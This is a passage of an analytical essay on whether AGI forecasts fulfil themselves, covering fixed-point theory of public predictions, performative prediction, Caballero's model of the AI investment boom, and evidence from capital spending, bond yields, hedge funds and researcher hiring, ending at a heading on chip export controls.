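Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished private predictions, which cannot affect events, from public ones, which can. Suppose a candidate would win 60% of the vote if nobody published a poll, but some of her supporters stay at home when she seems to be winning easily. She loses half a point for every point above 50% in a published forecast. A pollster who privately predicts 60% will be right, but if he publishes that prediction, she will get 55%.

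He can still publish a correct forecast. If he says 56.7%, she loses about 3.3 points and gets 56.7%. This is a fixed point. If R(f) is the outcome that follows when someone publishes the forecast f, a fixed point is any forecast for which

R(f) = f.

The forecast of 56.7% also fulfils itself in the strict sense. She would have won 60% without it, but it led some voters to react against her lead, which reduced her share to 56.7%. The less precise forecast that she would win does not fulfil itself in this sense, because she would have won anyway.

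Grunberg, Modigliani and Simon showed that a fixed point must exist if the outcome has a lowest and a highest possible value and R is continuous, meaning that a tiny change in the forecast never makes the outcome jump. Simon's argument uses a graph with the forecast along the bottom and the outcome up the side, both running from 0% to 100%. Forecasts that come true lie on the diagonal. Since the outcome cannot be below 0% or above 100%, the curve of R starts on or above the diagonal and ends on or below it. A continuous curve between those two points must meet the diagonal somewhere.

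Forecasts of AGI could fail either condition. Suppose a government will ban large training runs if the leading forecast is earlier than 2035, and that AGI would arrive in 2045 with the ban and in 2032 without it. A leading forecast of 2033 would trigger the ban and be 12 years too early, while a forecast of 2036 would leave companies free to train and be four years too late. No forecast can be correct, because the arrival date jumps from 2045 to 2032 once the forecast reaches 2035.

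Dates also have no upper limit. If laboratories always relaxed a little after hearing a forecast, so that AGI arrived a year later than forecast, every forecast would be wrong even though the response was continuous. Forecasting the probability that AGI arrives by 2035 avoids this problem, because a probability must lie between 0% and 100%.

The theorem shows that a correct public forecast can exist, contrary to Morgenstern's claim, but it doesn't show how to find one. To do that, a pollster needs to know how voters respond to polls and can at least study earlier elections, whereas an AGI forecaster has no earlier arrivals of AGI to study.

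### A forecast of 2030

Another invented example separates a forecast's influence from its accuracy. Suppose AGI would arrive in 2045 if people forecast 2045, and that each year by which the forecast is earlier brings arrival forward by 0.4 years, because earlier dates attract more money. Then

R(f) = 2045 − 0.4 × (2045 − f).

A forecast of 2030 is 15 years earlier than 2045, so it brings AGI forward by six years, to 2039. The forecast would greatly influence history but still be wrong by nine years.

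The forecaster might notice this and try 2039 instead, but she has to make her revisions on paper, before publishing. With a forecast of 2039, AGI would arrive in 2042.6. If she tried 2042.6, it would arrive in 2044.0. Each revision leaves 40% of the previous gap to 2045, so her forecasts converge on 2045, the only fixed point.

The result depends on how far arrival moves when the forecast moves by a year. The table varies this number and keeps 2045 as a fixed point. A negative number means that early forecasts delay arrival, for instance by alarming regulators.

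| Years arrival moves per year of forecast | Arrival if the forecast is 2030 | Result of repeated revision |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2039 | Settles at 2045 |
| 1 | 2030 | None needed, since every date is right |
| 1.2 | 2027 | Moves ever further from 2045 |
| −0.5 | 2052.5 | Swings to either side of 2045 and settles there |
| −1.2 | 2063 | Swings ever more widely |

Enthusiasts who say AGI will come whenever people decide to believe in it are in effect claiming a response of 1. That seems very unlikely over any wide range of dates, because some of the work takes time no matter how much money is available. With a response of 1.2, AGI would come even sooner than the optimists had forecast.

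A forecast of 2045 is correct in every row. The formula does not specify when AGI would arrive if nobody made a forecast, so it cannot show whether the 2045 forecast is self-fulfilling.

### When several forecasts would be right

Beliefs affect the outcome more when the response to them is S-shaped. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that forecasters publish a probability that AGI will arrive by 2035. Investors ignore forecasts of 30% or less, so the true probability stays at 10%. Between 30% and 60%, each extra percentage point in the forecast attracts enough money to raise the true probability by two points. Above 60%, the true probability stays at 70% because researchers have no useful way to spend more money.

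This curve has three fixed points, at 10%, 50% and 70%. If forecasters start at 45%, the true probability is 40%. A forecast of 40% lowers it to 30%, and a forecast of 30% lowers it to 10%, where it stays. If they start at 55%, the same process takes them up to 60% and then 70%. A forecast of 50% is correct but unstable, since a small error in either direction leads away from it.

In such a world, either pessimists or optimists could therefore be right, depending on which of them people believed. Checking whether the prevailing forecast was accurate would not settle their disagreement, because a forecast of 10% would be accurate if people believed it, and so would a forecast of 70%. The claim that belief selects the future makes most sense in this situation. Merton's bank is similar, because depositors can turn out to be right whether they expect it to survive or to fail.

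But several fixed points can exist only if, somewhere along the curve, raising the forecast by one percentage point raises the true probability by more than one point. In the 2045 example, shifting the forecast by a year shifts the arrival date by only 0.4 years, so there is just one fixed point. The height of the curve also depends on the technology. If no available method could produce AGI by 2035, the curve would be flat at zero, and the only correct forecast would be zero. Japan's Fifth Generation project probably faced a nearly flat curve.

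### Predictions made over and over

Computer scientists ran into the same problem in systems that make millions of small predictions. When a video site predicts that a viewer will like a video, it displays the video prominently, which makes her more likely to watch it. When a traffic service predicts that a road will be empty, it sends drivers there, and they fill the road. Standard machine learning assumes that a model's predictions have no effect on the data. Juan Carlos Perdomo and colleagues dropped that assumption in 2020 and founded the study of performative prediction, which Hardt and Mendler-Dünner review.

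They write D(m) for the data that result when a company uses the model m. The model's performative risk is its average error on the data that it helped to produce:

PR(m) = Risk(m, D(m)).

A model is performatively stable if no other model would do better on D(m), the data that result from using it. It is performatively optimal if no other model would have a lower performative risk once the company had switched to it and people had reacted. A stable model need not be optimal. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable models to echo chambers, because a company that uses one never finds a reason to change it in the data it collects.

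Suppose the S-shaped curve above described clicks on a certain kind of video, and the site used its predicted click rate to decide how prominently to display the video. If the site predicts 70%, viewers click 70% of the time. With a click counted as 1 and no click as 0, the average error, measured as the squared difference between prediction and result, is 0.21. On these data, a prediction of 10% would have an error of 0.57, so an engineer would reject it. But if the site switched to 10% anyway, it would display the video less, clicks would fall to 10%, and the error would drop to 0.09. The prediction of 70% is therefore stable even though the optimal prediction is 10%.

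"Optimal" refers only to error. The site has become more accurate by hiding a video that people would have watched. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner call this steering, as opposed to learning, in which a company reduces error by fitting the existing data better. Companies whose predictions reach many people can do both.

In practice, companies deal with changing data by retraining their models on whatever has come in since the last version. Perdomo and colleagues proved that repeated retraining leads to a single stable model if

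ε < γ / β.

Here ε measures how much the data can change when the model changes by a given amount, γ measures how sharply the error rises away from the best model for fixed data, and β measures how strongly a change in the data alters the slope of the error. Each round of retraining shrinks the distance from the stable model to at most εβ/γ times its previous value. Retraining therefore converges on the stable model if εβ/γ is below 1, which requires people's reactions to the model to be weak enough.

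For squared error, γ and β are equal, so the condition is that ε is less than 1. In the 2045 example ε is 0.4, so each revision removed 60% of the remaining distance. On the S-shaped curve ε reaches 2, so the guarantee does not apply, and retraining ends at 10% or 70% depending on where it started.

A forecast of a single AGI date fits this framework poorly. The video site sees clicks within hours and can retrain on them. A forecaster who says 2030 this year and 2032 next year is responding to new models, new spending or new arguments, because she has not yet seen the arrival date that her earlier forecast produced. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner also note that performative prediction concerns many individual predictions, each affecting one person's behaviour, whereas economists had studied a central forecast of a total. AGI timelines are closer to the economists' case, except that many forecasters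 publish different dates at once.

The basic framework also fits AGI forecasts poorly because it assumes that using the same model always produces the same data, whatever happened before. If a forecast that AGI will arrive in 2035 leads companies to build data centres, those data centres will already exist when the same forecast is published five years later. Scaling laws fit the framework's repeated setting better because engineers reuse them for each large training run.

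### Caballero's model of the AI boom

In *Speculative Growth and the AI "Bubble"*, Ricardo Caballero (2026), an economist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, models how high prices for AI companies can leave the economy permanently larger, even if those prices are too high and later fall. This can happen because the capital that investors buy in the meantime, such as data centres, remains after their optimism fades. People usually ask instead whether the high prices reflect real prospects or a bubble.

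The model starts with the effect of prices on investment. Let K be the amount of capital, meaning machines, buildings and data centres, and let q be the market value of installed capital divided by the cost of replacing it. If q is high, companies gain by building more. Caballero writes the growth rate of capital as

growth of K = ψ log q − δ,

where ψ measures how strongly investment responds to valuation and δ is the rate at which capital wears out. Suppose, for illustration, that ψ is 0.5 and δ is 10% a year. Capital then stays constant when q is about 1.22 and grows by about 10% a year when q is 1.5. Call the value that keeps capital constant q̄.

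AI capital does tasks that workers used to do, so its owners receive income that would otherwise have gone to wages. Caballero assumes that these owners want to save more as they become wealthier, so they accept a lower return. In the long run the return they require is ρ/(1 + θW), where W is their wealth, ρ is the return they would require if wealth gave them no extra reason to save, and θ is the strength of that extra reason. If ρ is 6% and θW rises from 0.5 to 2, the required return falls from 4% to 2%. Funding a large stock of capital therefore becomes cheaper once the capital exists.

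In a steady state, nothing pushes the capital stock or its price to change. This requires

d(K) = q̄ [δ + ρ / (1 + θq̄K)].

The left side is the yearly income that owners receive from a unit of capital. The right side is the yearly income they need to keep holding it, which covers wear and the return they require.

The right side falls steadily as K grows, because the owners become wealthier. The left side also falls at first, because each extra machine adds less when the number of workers is fixed. But once companies start using AI capital, more capital also means more AI labour, and the income from each unit of capital stops falling. It falls again only when shortages of data, electricity or organisational capacity stop companies from deploying more AI. If that limit is far enough away and the level part of the income curve lies in the right range, the two sides can be equal at three values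 of K, giving three steady states. In the lowest, the economy has not begun to use AI capital; in the highest, AI has transformed production; and the middle one is the threshold between them. Without the extra saving motive (θ = 0), there would normally be only one steady state.

This looks like the S-shaped curve, where investors can choose the high state by expecting it, but in Caballero's July 2026 version they cannot. Investors who start in the low state and forecast correctly stay there, even if they know that the high state exists. Capital can justify a high price only by delivering the expected returns at every stage of the move to the high state, and it cannot do that in an economy with little capital. Caballero's draft of 13 May 2026 was closer to the S-shaped curve, with high valuations that were rational as long as investors' beliefs stayed coordinated.

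What can move the economy is a mistake. Suppose investors believe that AI capital will earn an extra return that it doesn't really earn. They bid up q, and companies build. Evidence gradually corrects the belief, which Caballero describes with the formula

x = x₀ / (1 + h₀t),

where x is the imagined extra return after t years, x₀ is its starting value and h₀ is the initial speed of learning. If investors begin by imagining four extra percentage points and h₀ is 0.5 a year, they still imagine two points after two years and one point after six.

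Meanwhile, once companies have begun to deploy AI, each additional unit of capital reduces the optimism required to keep the economy moving toward the high state, until none is required at the middle threshold. If capital crosses that threshold before optimism falls below the required level, prices come down but the capital stays, and the economy continues to the high state. If optimism fades too soon, prices crash, companies stop replacing the extra capital as it wears out, and the economy returns to where it began. In Caballero's illustration, the same initial optimism is enough to reach the high state when investors learn slowly but not when they learn quickly. Greater optimism cannot always make up for fast learning, because very high prices would direct so much output into investment that the owners of capital would have nothing left to consume.

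Investors' forecast of extra returns is wrong whether the boom succeeds or fails. If it succeeds, however, a forecast that AI capital would transform the economy comes true, and only because of the investors' mistake, so a historian could fairly call that forecast self-fulfilling. Workers do better than investors in the model. Their share of income falls, but their wages end up higher if the boom succeeds and never drop below the starting level if it fails.

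### What the model leaves out

Caballero describes all his figures as illustrative and has not fitted the model to data, so it cannot show where the threshold lies or whether actual AI investment is near it. He cites a finding by Andrews and Farboodi that long-term US government bond yields fall around major AI model releases, which fits his prediction of lower interest rates in the high state. This is modest support, because yields could also fall if investors took the releases as a sign of greater risk or slower consumption growth.

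The result also depends on AI capital earning more than it costs to replace, which Caballero makes a condition for the high state. He assumes that all capital wears out at the same rate, but AI chips can become obsolete much faster than buildings or power lines. If a data centre's chips need replacing every few years, less of the boom's capital will remain when prices correct, and the high state may not exist. His reassuring result about wages depends on the assumption that companies expand ordinary capital along with AI, so workers always have at least as much equipment as before.

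Most importantly for forecasts of AGI, the model concerns how much capital people accumulate. It assumes that AI capital can already do workers' tasks, and it fixes how much work each unit does. Optimism leads people to build more data centres, but it doesn't make the systems in them more capable. An economy could reach the high state with software that handles invoices and customer calls but is far from AGI. Such a boom would bring AGI much closer only if more compute is the main thing AGI requires.

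## Have AGI and scaling forecasts moved money and chips?

Unlike the hypothetical booms in Caballero's model, real investment in AI is documented in announcements, accounts, contracts and court exhibits. Anyone who uses these records to show that forecasts drove this investment has to address the ordinary explanation that companies buy chips because customers pay for what the chips do.

Three tests can help show whether forecasts moved money and chips. The first is whether investors paid before there was much revenue, or before there was good evidence that larger models would work. If they did, they must have acted on an expectation. The second is whether believers invested differently from doubters with similar means, since both groups should invest alike if the belief makes no difference. The third is what reasons decision-makers gave in filings, contracts or testimony, where they can be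 penalized for false statements. Each test can mislead, because investors may be early for reasons unrelated to AGI, believers may differ from doubters in other ways, and a stated reason may be a pretext. A case that passes all three would still be fairly convincing.

### Microsoft's first billion

In March 2019 OpenAI, until then purely a non-profit, created a company that could take investors' money. It said it would need to invest billions of dollars in computing over the following years, and capped its first investors' returns at 100 times what they put in. An investor who expected either the full 100-fold return or nothing would break even on average with a 1% chance of success, so funding OpenAI did not require believing AGI was likely. In a warning it later published, OpenAI advised investors to see their money "in the spirit of a donation", since nobody knew what role money would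 play after AGI.

Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI that July. OpenAI said the investment would support building AGI "with widely distributed economic benefits". The companies would develop a computing platform on Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Azure would become OpenAI's exclusive cloud provider. OpenAI said it could cover its costs by building a product, but that doing so would change its focus. It planned instead to license some of its "pre-AGI technologies", with Microsoft as its preferred partner.

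Some scaling results existed before the deal. In 2017 researchers at the Chinese company Baidu found that error fell predictably as training data grew, in translation, speech recognition and other tasks. In February 2019 OpenAI described four sizes of its language model GPT-2, and the larger ones did better. But OpenAI didn't publish its paper on scaling laws until January 2020, six months after the deal, and the much larger GPT-3 followed that May. Its researchers probably knew some of this earlier and may have told Microsoft. Even so, the evidence concerned how well a model predicts text, and nobody had shown that a bigger one would make money, so the investment clearly passes the test of timing. Fortune later reported that OpenAI expected less than $30 million of revenue in 2022, by which time Microsoft had reportedly invested about $3 billion.

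Microsoft's reasons were more mixed than the announcement suggests. In June 2019 its chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, told Satya Nadella, the chief executive, and Bill Gates in an email that he was "very, very worried" about Google's lead in training large models. Microsoft had needed about six months to reproduce one of Google's language models because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Nadella replied that the email explained why he wanted to do the deal. The email became public in 2024 through the US government's antitrust case against Google. The released text is about catching up and gives no date for AGI. Because Scott was writing privately, the email is better evidence of motive than a press release.

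But both competition and expectations moved the money. Google's lead was worrying only if large models were going to matter, and in 2019 that was still a forecast.

The comparison with doubters is weaker. Amazon had the largest cloud business and plenty of money, but made no comparable investment in an AI laboratory until it backed Anthropic in 2023. Its executives may have doubted that scaling would be profitable, or they may have had other priorities.

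The money did go into chips. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on a cluster that Microsoft provided, and in May 2020 Microsoft announced that it had built OpenAI a supercomputer with 10,000 graphics processors. Google was training its own language models and had larger ones by 2022, so someone would have built such systems anyway. But an expectation about scale, held before there was revenue to support it, probably got the systems built a year or two earlier.

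### Money spent and money promised

By 2025 the sums were hundreds of times larger. Amazon, Microsoft, Meta and Google's parent company Alphabet spent about $410 billion on capital expenditure that year, mostly for data centres and their equipment. After their first-quarter results in 2026, they planned to spend about $725 billion that year. *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026) puts their combined guidance at $720–740 billion at the end of October, up from a little over $640 billion in January.

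Company guidance covers planned spending. Actual spending in the first nine months of 2026 was more than $515 billion, according to Fitzgerald. *Yapay zekâ için servet harcadılar! 9 ayda 497 milyar dolarlık yatırım*, an article on a Turkish investment site, reports $496.7 billion of purchases, up from $257.4 billion a year earlier. Leased equipment probably explains the gap. By either figure, the companies would have to spend more than $200 billion in the remaining three months to meet their plans.

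OpenAI's plans have been much less stable. In November 2025, Altman spoke of commitments worth about $1.4 trillion over eight years. Three months later, CNBC reported that OpenAI was telling investors it expected to spend about $600 billion on compute by 2030. The two figures cover different periods and perhaps different things, but the first was a poor guide to future spending.

Contracts are firmer. Anthropic applied to sell shares to the public in October 2026 and had to list its obligations in a prospectus. Mint's *Anthropic's IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* reports that these include $900.9 billion of long-term purchase commitments and leases, mostly for computing, with about half of the total due by 2030. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity* describes two of the largest deals, which commit Anthropic to paying Amazon at least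 $110 billion by April 2036 and SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, up to $120.5 billion by some point in 2029.

The firmest evidence comes from Nvidia, which sells most of the chips. It reported revenue of $115.8 billion for the quarter that ended on 25 October 2026, 103% more than a year earlier, and $107.6 billion of it came from data centres. These figures can't be added to the others, because the same dollar may pass from Anthropic to Amazon to Nvidia and appear in all three companies' accounts.

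### Reasons to build without AGI

The timing of investment is much less useful as evidence for 2026 than for 2019, because AI revenue is now large enough to give executives a reason to build whether or not they expect AGI. OpenAI's finance chief put its annualised revenue at more than $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. Anthropic took in $41 million in 2023 and $33 billion in the first nine months of 2026. ynet's *אלפבית פספסה התחזיות לרבעון ושרפה מזומנים בקצב גבוה* reports that in the third quarter Google's cloud revenue rose 102.6% to $30.7 billion and Azure's rose 48% to $33.2 billion. Finance.ua's *Техногиганты потеряли $900 млрд капитализации из-за ИИ*, citing the Financial Times, reports that Amazon's rose 39% to $46 billion. The three businesses' combined revenue for the quarter was about $39 billion higher than a year earlier.

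Customers pay because the models have become more useful, above all for writing software. For any one year, this usefulness is an alternative explanation to the forecasts, but over a longer period it is partly a result of them, because laboratories trained the useful models with money they had raised when there was little revenue.

Competition also explains some of the spending. *Strategic wealth accumulation under transformative AI*, a post about how people might save in anticipation of AI, quotes Nadella predicting that companies will build too much and that "everybody's going to race". A company can therefore join the race even if it expects some of the capacity to be wasted.

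Cheap finance explains less of the spending, which accelerated after central banks raised interest rates sharply in 2022 and 2023. The four companies also paid for most of it themselves. In the first nine months of 2026, their operations brought in $498 billion, almost exactly what they spent, and Alphabet and Meta stopped buying back their own shares, on which they had spent more than $66 billion in the same months of 2025. Borrowing is becoming more important. According to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema*, the four companies and Oracle issued $218 billion of bonds in those nine months.

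Spending across the four companies also doesn't correlate with belief in AGI. Amazon plans to spend the most, about $220 billion (some of it on warehouses), although its leaders talk about AGI far less than Altman does. Meta was already spending heavily while Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist until late 2025, argued that language models would never reach human-level intelligence. Four companies are a very small sample, but the pattern is hard to reconcile with the idea that their executives' AGI timelines set their budgets.

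*Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading of the prospectus, describes the core of Anthropic's business plan as "closing the loop", or having AI systems do the work of building better ones. Anthropic also claims that it will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A prospectus is a sales document, but a company can be sued for misleading statements in one, so this is good evidence that Anthropic signed its contracts partly because of a forecast of AI progress.

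Through those contracts, the belief affects companies that may not share it. Amazon can treat $110 billion from Anthropic as ordinary customer demand and build data centres to meet it. Demand then explains why Amazon builds, but part of that demand depends on what Anthropic expects AI to become.

### Bubble or demand?

People who see a bubble point first to cash flow. Alphabet, Meta and Amazon together had $36.4 billion left after capital spending in the third quarter of 2025, but a year later they were $45.2 billion short. The results alarmed investors, and the big technology companies lost almost $900 billion of market value. Bank of America thinks the largest cloud companies could spend as much as $1,163 billion in 2027, which would leave them about $163 billion short.

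The commitments are also lopsided. Kahn (2026) points out in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that Anthropic has to pay for its compute while its customers can leave at any time. Half of $900.9 billion, spread over the rest of the decade, is more than $100 billion a year, while Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was $16.8 billion, or $67 billion at an annual rate. Several of Anthropic's suppliers are also its shareholders, so some of the money that pays for the compute may have come from the companies that sell it.

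The other side can point out that Anthropic has paying customers. Mowshowitz notes that the company's operations generated cash in the first half of 2026, and that its reported loss of about $80 billion came from an accounting charge for the increased value of its convertible notes. Anthropic has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion. Analysts expect revenue of about $130 billion in 2027, which would cover the cost of compute but not much else. This forecast depends on recent growth continuing and does not require AGI.

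The case for demand seems much weaker for the data centres that companies have promised for 2028 and later than for those they built in 2026, because current demand is not evidence that there will be several times as many customers. A crash would suggest that expectations had attracted money that customers alone would not have justified, so it would not show that forecasts had no effect. Some of the capital would remain, as in Caballero's model.

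### What bond prices reveal

Interest rates may be a better measure of what investors expect from AI as a whole than share prices, which also reflect beliefs about which companies will profit from it. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that anyone who expects AI to transform the economy soon has less reason to save, either because they expect to be much richer and want to borrow against that wealth now, or because they expect to be dead and see little point in lending.

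A simplified version of the standard theory gives the interest rate after inflation as

r = ρ + m + γg,

where ρ is people's impatience, m the yearly chance of extinction, g the growth of consumption, and γ how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. With ρ at 1%, γ at 1, growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the rate is 3%. If investors expect growth of 10%, it rises to 11%. If they expect ordinary growth and a 5% yearly chance of extinction, it rises to 8%.

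When Chow and colleagues first made the argument in an online post, rates on 30- to 50-year loans were low, so they concluded that either transformative AI was unlikely for decades or markets were badly underestimating it. Either way, forecasts of early AGI had not persuaded the investors who set long-term rates. Those forecasts could still have moved much money into AI companies, because a small minority of investors is enough to fund a laboratory.

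Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) disputes the theory, arguing that economic growth can mean either more of the same goods or goods that nobody could buy before. If a dollar will buy a cure for dementia in 2040, people may prefer to save it until then, and interest rates could fall.

*Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025, revised July 2026) examines how US government bond yields, the returns that buyers receive, changed around 30 releases of new models by Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI between November 2022 and December 2025. At some maturities, yields fell by more than 0.1 percentage points on average and stayed lower for about six weeks. A fall of 0.1 percentage points adds about 2% to the price of a bond that makes a single payment in 20 years.

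Bond yields move for many reasons, so the study compared the actual release dates with 5,000 sets of random dates. For a window of 15 trading days on either side of a release, and after a correction for testing many bonds at once, the probability that a change this large would occur by chance was 3.9%. For 30 days on either side, it was 13.2%. A second method, which shifted the bond data backwards and forwards in time, gave 8% and 15%. This evidence is moderate and depends on the window.

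The result is stronger when the releases are grouped by how forecasts changed. On Metaculus, a website that pools people's predictions, the median date for general AI moved earlier around 17 of the releases and later around the other 13. The fall in yields was statistically significant only for the 17, with a corrected p-value of 0.007 over the shorter window. Removing any single release changed little, which matters because one came four days after Silicon Valley Bank collapsed.

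But yields fell, whereas Chow and colleagues' theory associates faster growth or greater danger with higher yields. Andrews and Farboodi calculate that, in the simplest model, the average release either lowered investors' expectations of yearly consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points or lowered the yearly probability they assign to an extreme outcome, such as extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It is odd that good news about AI would do either. They also discuss other explanations, such as that AI could enrich households that save a lot and buy bonds, or improve the government's finances. Nvidia's share price showed no consistent response to the releases, although few companies gain more from AI progress.

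Björkegren (2025) found in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that yields fell around the release of closed models, which only their developers can run, and rose around the release of open ones, which anyone can download. Both kinds of release are news of progress, so if the difference holds up, investors may be reacting more to who will profit from AI than to when AGI will come.

These studies are weaker evidence that forecasts influence markets than they might seem. A new model is evidence about what AI can do, and Metaculus forecasters and bond traders can both respond to it without paying attention to each other. A correlation between them therefore doesn't show that the forecasts moved the bond market. Economists could use the same method on days when somebody published an influential forecast and nobody released a model. Candidates include the 2024 essays by Altman and Amodei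 and a much longer essay from June of that year.

### Aschenbrenner's bet

Leopold Aschenbrenner published the 165-page *Situational Awareness* a few weeks after OpenAI dismissed him from its safety research. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". He argued that the compute behind the best models had been growing about threefold a year and that better methods added roughly another threefold, for a combined gain of about tenfold a year. A few more years at that rate would produce a jump as large as the one from GPT-2, which could barely write a coherent paragraph, to GPT-4.

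His investment forecast was too low. The essay predicted worldwide AI spending of about $500 billion in 2026, and four American companies together now expect to exceed that by more than $200 billion. The essay might have prompted some of this spending, since it was widely read in Silicon Valley, but Amazon and Microsoft also had their own customers, engineers and analysts to consult.

Late in 2024 Aschenbrenner started a hedge fund, named after the essay, with about $225 million. *Von plus 439 auf minus 67 Prozent*, an article on a German investment site, says the fund returned 193% in 2025 and 439% in the first half of 2026. The fund had invested about four dollars in shares for every dollar of capital, so a 17% fall in the shares would wipe out about two-thirds of its capital. When AI hardware shares dropped in July, it lost 67%, and its lenders demanded more collateral. On 30 July the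 hedge fund Citadel bought most of the shares it held, and many of them rose by 20% or more that day.

The fund still finished September up 88.5% for the year, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Hedge Fund Lost 65% in One Quarter*. Aschenbrenner blamed the loss on borrowing, not on his view of AI. Hedgeweek's *Situational Awareness loses 65% in Q3 after leveraged AI bets unravel* also attributes the loss to leverage, and the arithmetic supports this explanation.

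A forecaster with money at stake has a reason to be careful, and Aschenbrenner clearly invests as though he believes his forecasts. But his returns over a few months depend on what other investors think, so neither the 439% gain nor the July loss is much evidence about AGI in 2027. He also profits if people believe him. In November he called Anthropic "shockingly cheap", and am730's *「AI股神」旗下基金據報第三季蝕65% 首9月回報率近九成* reports that Anthropic had been the fund's largest unlisted holding before its shares began trading. His revenue forecasts are at least easy to check. He expects Anthropic's annualized revenue to reach $420 billion by the end of 2027 if constraints bind tightly, and $1.2 trillion if they don't.

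The fund itself probably didn't pay for many chips. Someone who buys existing shares pays the previous owner, and the company benefits only indirectly, when a higher share price makes it cheaper to raise money. At its peak the fund had about $45 billion, including loans and private stakes, while the four largest companies were spending around $200 billion a quarter. The fund could matter more to small companies. At the end of September it held a stake of more than $440 million in SharonAI, an Australian company that rents out computing power, according to NDTV Profit's *He Wrote A Seminal AI Paper At 24*.

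SharonAI's shares then lost 58% in October, and those of two similar companies, Iren and Nebius, lost 41% and 35%. NDTV Profit links the fall partly to remarks by Altman and Amodei in September that made investors worry about a slowdown in AI development. This resembles the case proposed earlier, in which confidence falls while customers keep buying. Cloud revenue was still growing fast, and the four large companies hardly changed their plans, lowering the top of their combined range from $745 billion to $740 billion.

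Talk about the future may have moved share prices a lot and the biggest construction budgets very little, which favours demand and competition as explanations of those budgets. But the evidence covers only a few weeks, and investors were worried about the pace of AI development, which is different from giving up on AGI. The companies had also already signed most of the contracts for 2026, so budgets for 2027 will be a better test.

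### Memory, power and grid connections

Microsoft cut its spending forecast by $5 billion because other companies were late in delivering data centre capacity, as Fitzgerald reports. It had the money but couldn't spend it in time, so even this cut had little to do with doubt.

Memory is one of the tightest constraints. AI processors need stacks of fast memory beside them, and three companies, SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, make nearly all of it. Each bit of this memory takes roughly three times as much silicon as a bit of ordinary memory, and a new factory takes years to build. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* reports that Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers rose from $119 billion to $390 billion in two quarters, with multiyear memory contracts accounting for most of the latest increase. Nvidia will owe this money even if its customers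 lose interest. A forecast of demand has become an obligation, much as van Lente described. That obligation gives memory makers a reason to build factories they might otherwise have thought too risky.

Until those factories open, some of the extra money only raises prices. The four companies' spending in the third quarter was 84% higher than a year before. If equipment prices had risen 20% in that time, the companies would have received only 53% more equipment. Spending figures can therefore exaggerate how much compute a forecast has added.

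Electricity supply takes even longer to expand. In November 2025 Nadella said that power was Microsoft's biggest problem, and that he could end up with chips in stock that he had nowhere to plug in. A one-gigawatt data centre uses about as much power as a large nuclear reactor produces. Researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory found that American power projects that began operating in 2023 had typically requested a grid connection almost five years earlier. Some companies avoid the wait for a connection by generating power on site, but makers of large gas turbines already have years of orders to fill.

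Shortages benefit whoever owns the scarce goods, and Aschenbrenner seems to have understood this. In September his fund held options on memory companies and on Bloom Energy, which sells fuel cells for on-site power. A forecast of AGI in 2027 can raise money within weeks of publication, but a power station ordered because of that forecast will probably open after 2027 if it has to wait for a grid connection.

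## Have AGI forecasts moved researchers and governments, and in which direction?

Forecasts of AGI could affect people and laws sooner than they affect the electricity supply, because a researcher can change jobs in weeks and a government can ban the sale of a chip overnight, while power stations take years to build. The direction of that effect is also harder to predict, since someone who becomes convinced that AGI is near and dangerous may try to stop it or to build it before someone worse does.

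### Why researchers changed jobs

AI researchers began leaving universities for companies before most of them took AGI seriously. The share of new AI PhDs from North American universities who went into industry rose from 21% in 2004 to almost 70% in 2020, Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* in 2023. Companies paid far more and had the hardware to train large models. By 2021 their models were on average 29 times as large as those from universities, so a young researcher who wanted to train a large model had good reason to leave even if she thought AGI was a fantasy.

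OpenAI's first recruits are a better case for the influence of belief. OpenAI paid Ilya Sutskever, who left Google to help found it, more than $1.9 million in 2016, but he said he had turned down offers several times as large. Other founding members also refused more money elsewhere. But the recruits may have joined for the freedom to publish and the chance to work with each other, neither of which depends on when AGI arrives.

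In June 2025 Meta paid $14.3 billion for 49% of Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and put Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in charge of a new laboratory for superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's head, wrote that superintelligence was "now in sight". According to the New York Times, a 24-year-old researcher named Matt Deitke turned down about $125 million over four years, met Zuckerberg, and accepted when Meta doubled the offer. The extra money probably influenced him more than any change in his beliefs about AGI. Compute also mattered to recruits, who Zuckerberg said were asking for as few subordinates and as many graphics processors as possible.

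Such offers could make financial sense even if Meta did not expect superintelligence soon. Deitke's pay came to about $63 million a year, less than a thousandth of the roughly $72 billion that Meta spent on capital in 2025. If he could make that equipment even 1% more productive, the gain would be worth more than his pay.

Pay and belief are also hard to separate as motives, because laboratories pay partly in shares whose value depends partly on investors expecting AGI. An engineer who joins for the money may therefore be responding to investors' forecasts.

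The clearest evidence that people believe AGI forecasts comes from those who gave up money. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024, having lost confidence that it would handle AGI responsibly. He refused to sign an agreement not to criticise the company, and expected this to cost him shares worth about $1.7 million, most of his family's wealth. OpenAI later said he could keep them. AI safety work is also hard to explain without the forecasts, since few customers pay for research on controlling systems that don't exist yet. Stephen McAleese estimated that the field had about 400 full-time workers in 2022 and 1,100 in 2025. Many of their salaries come from donors who share the forecasts.

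Even this shows concern about AGI more than belief in a particular date. A person who expects AGI in 2045 might also think it worth devoting a career to. To isolate the effect of short timelines, someone would have to record when researchers expected AGI before they received job offers, then compare the choices of those with early and late forecasts when the pay and compute were similar.

### Chip export controls

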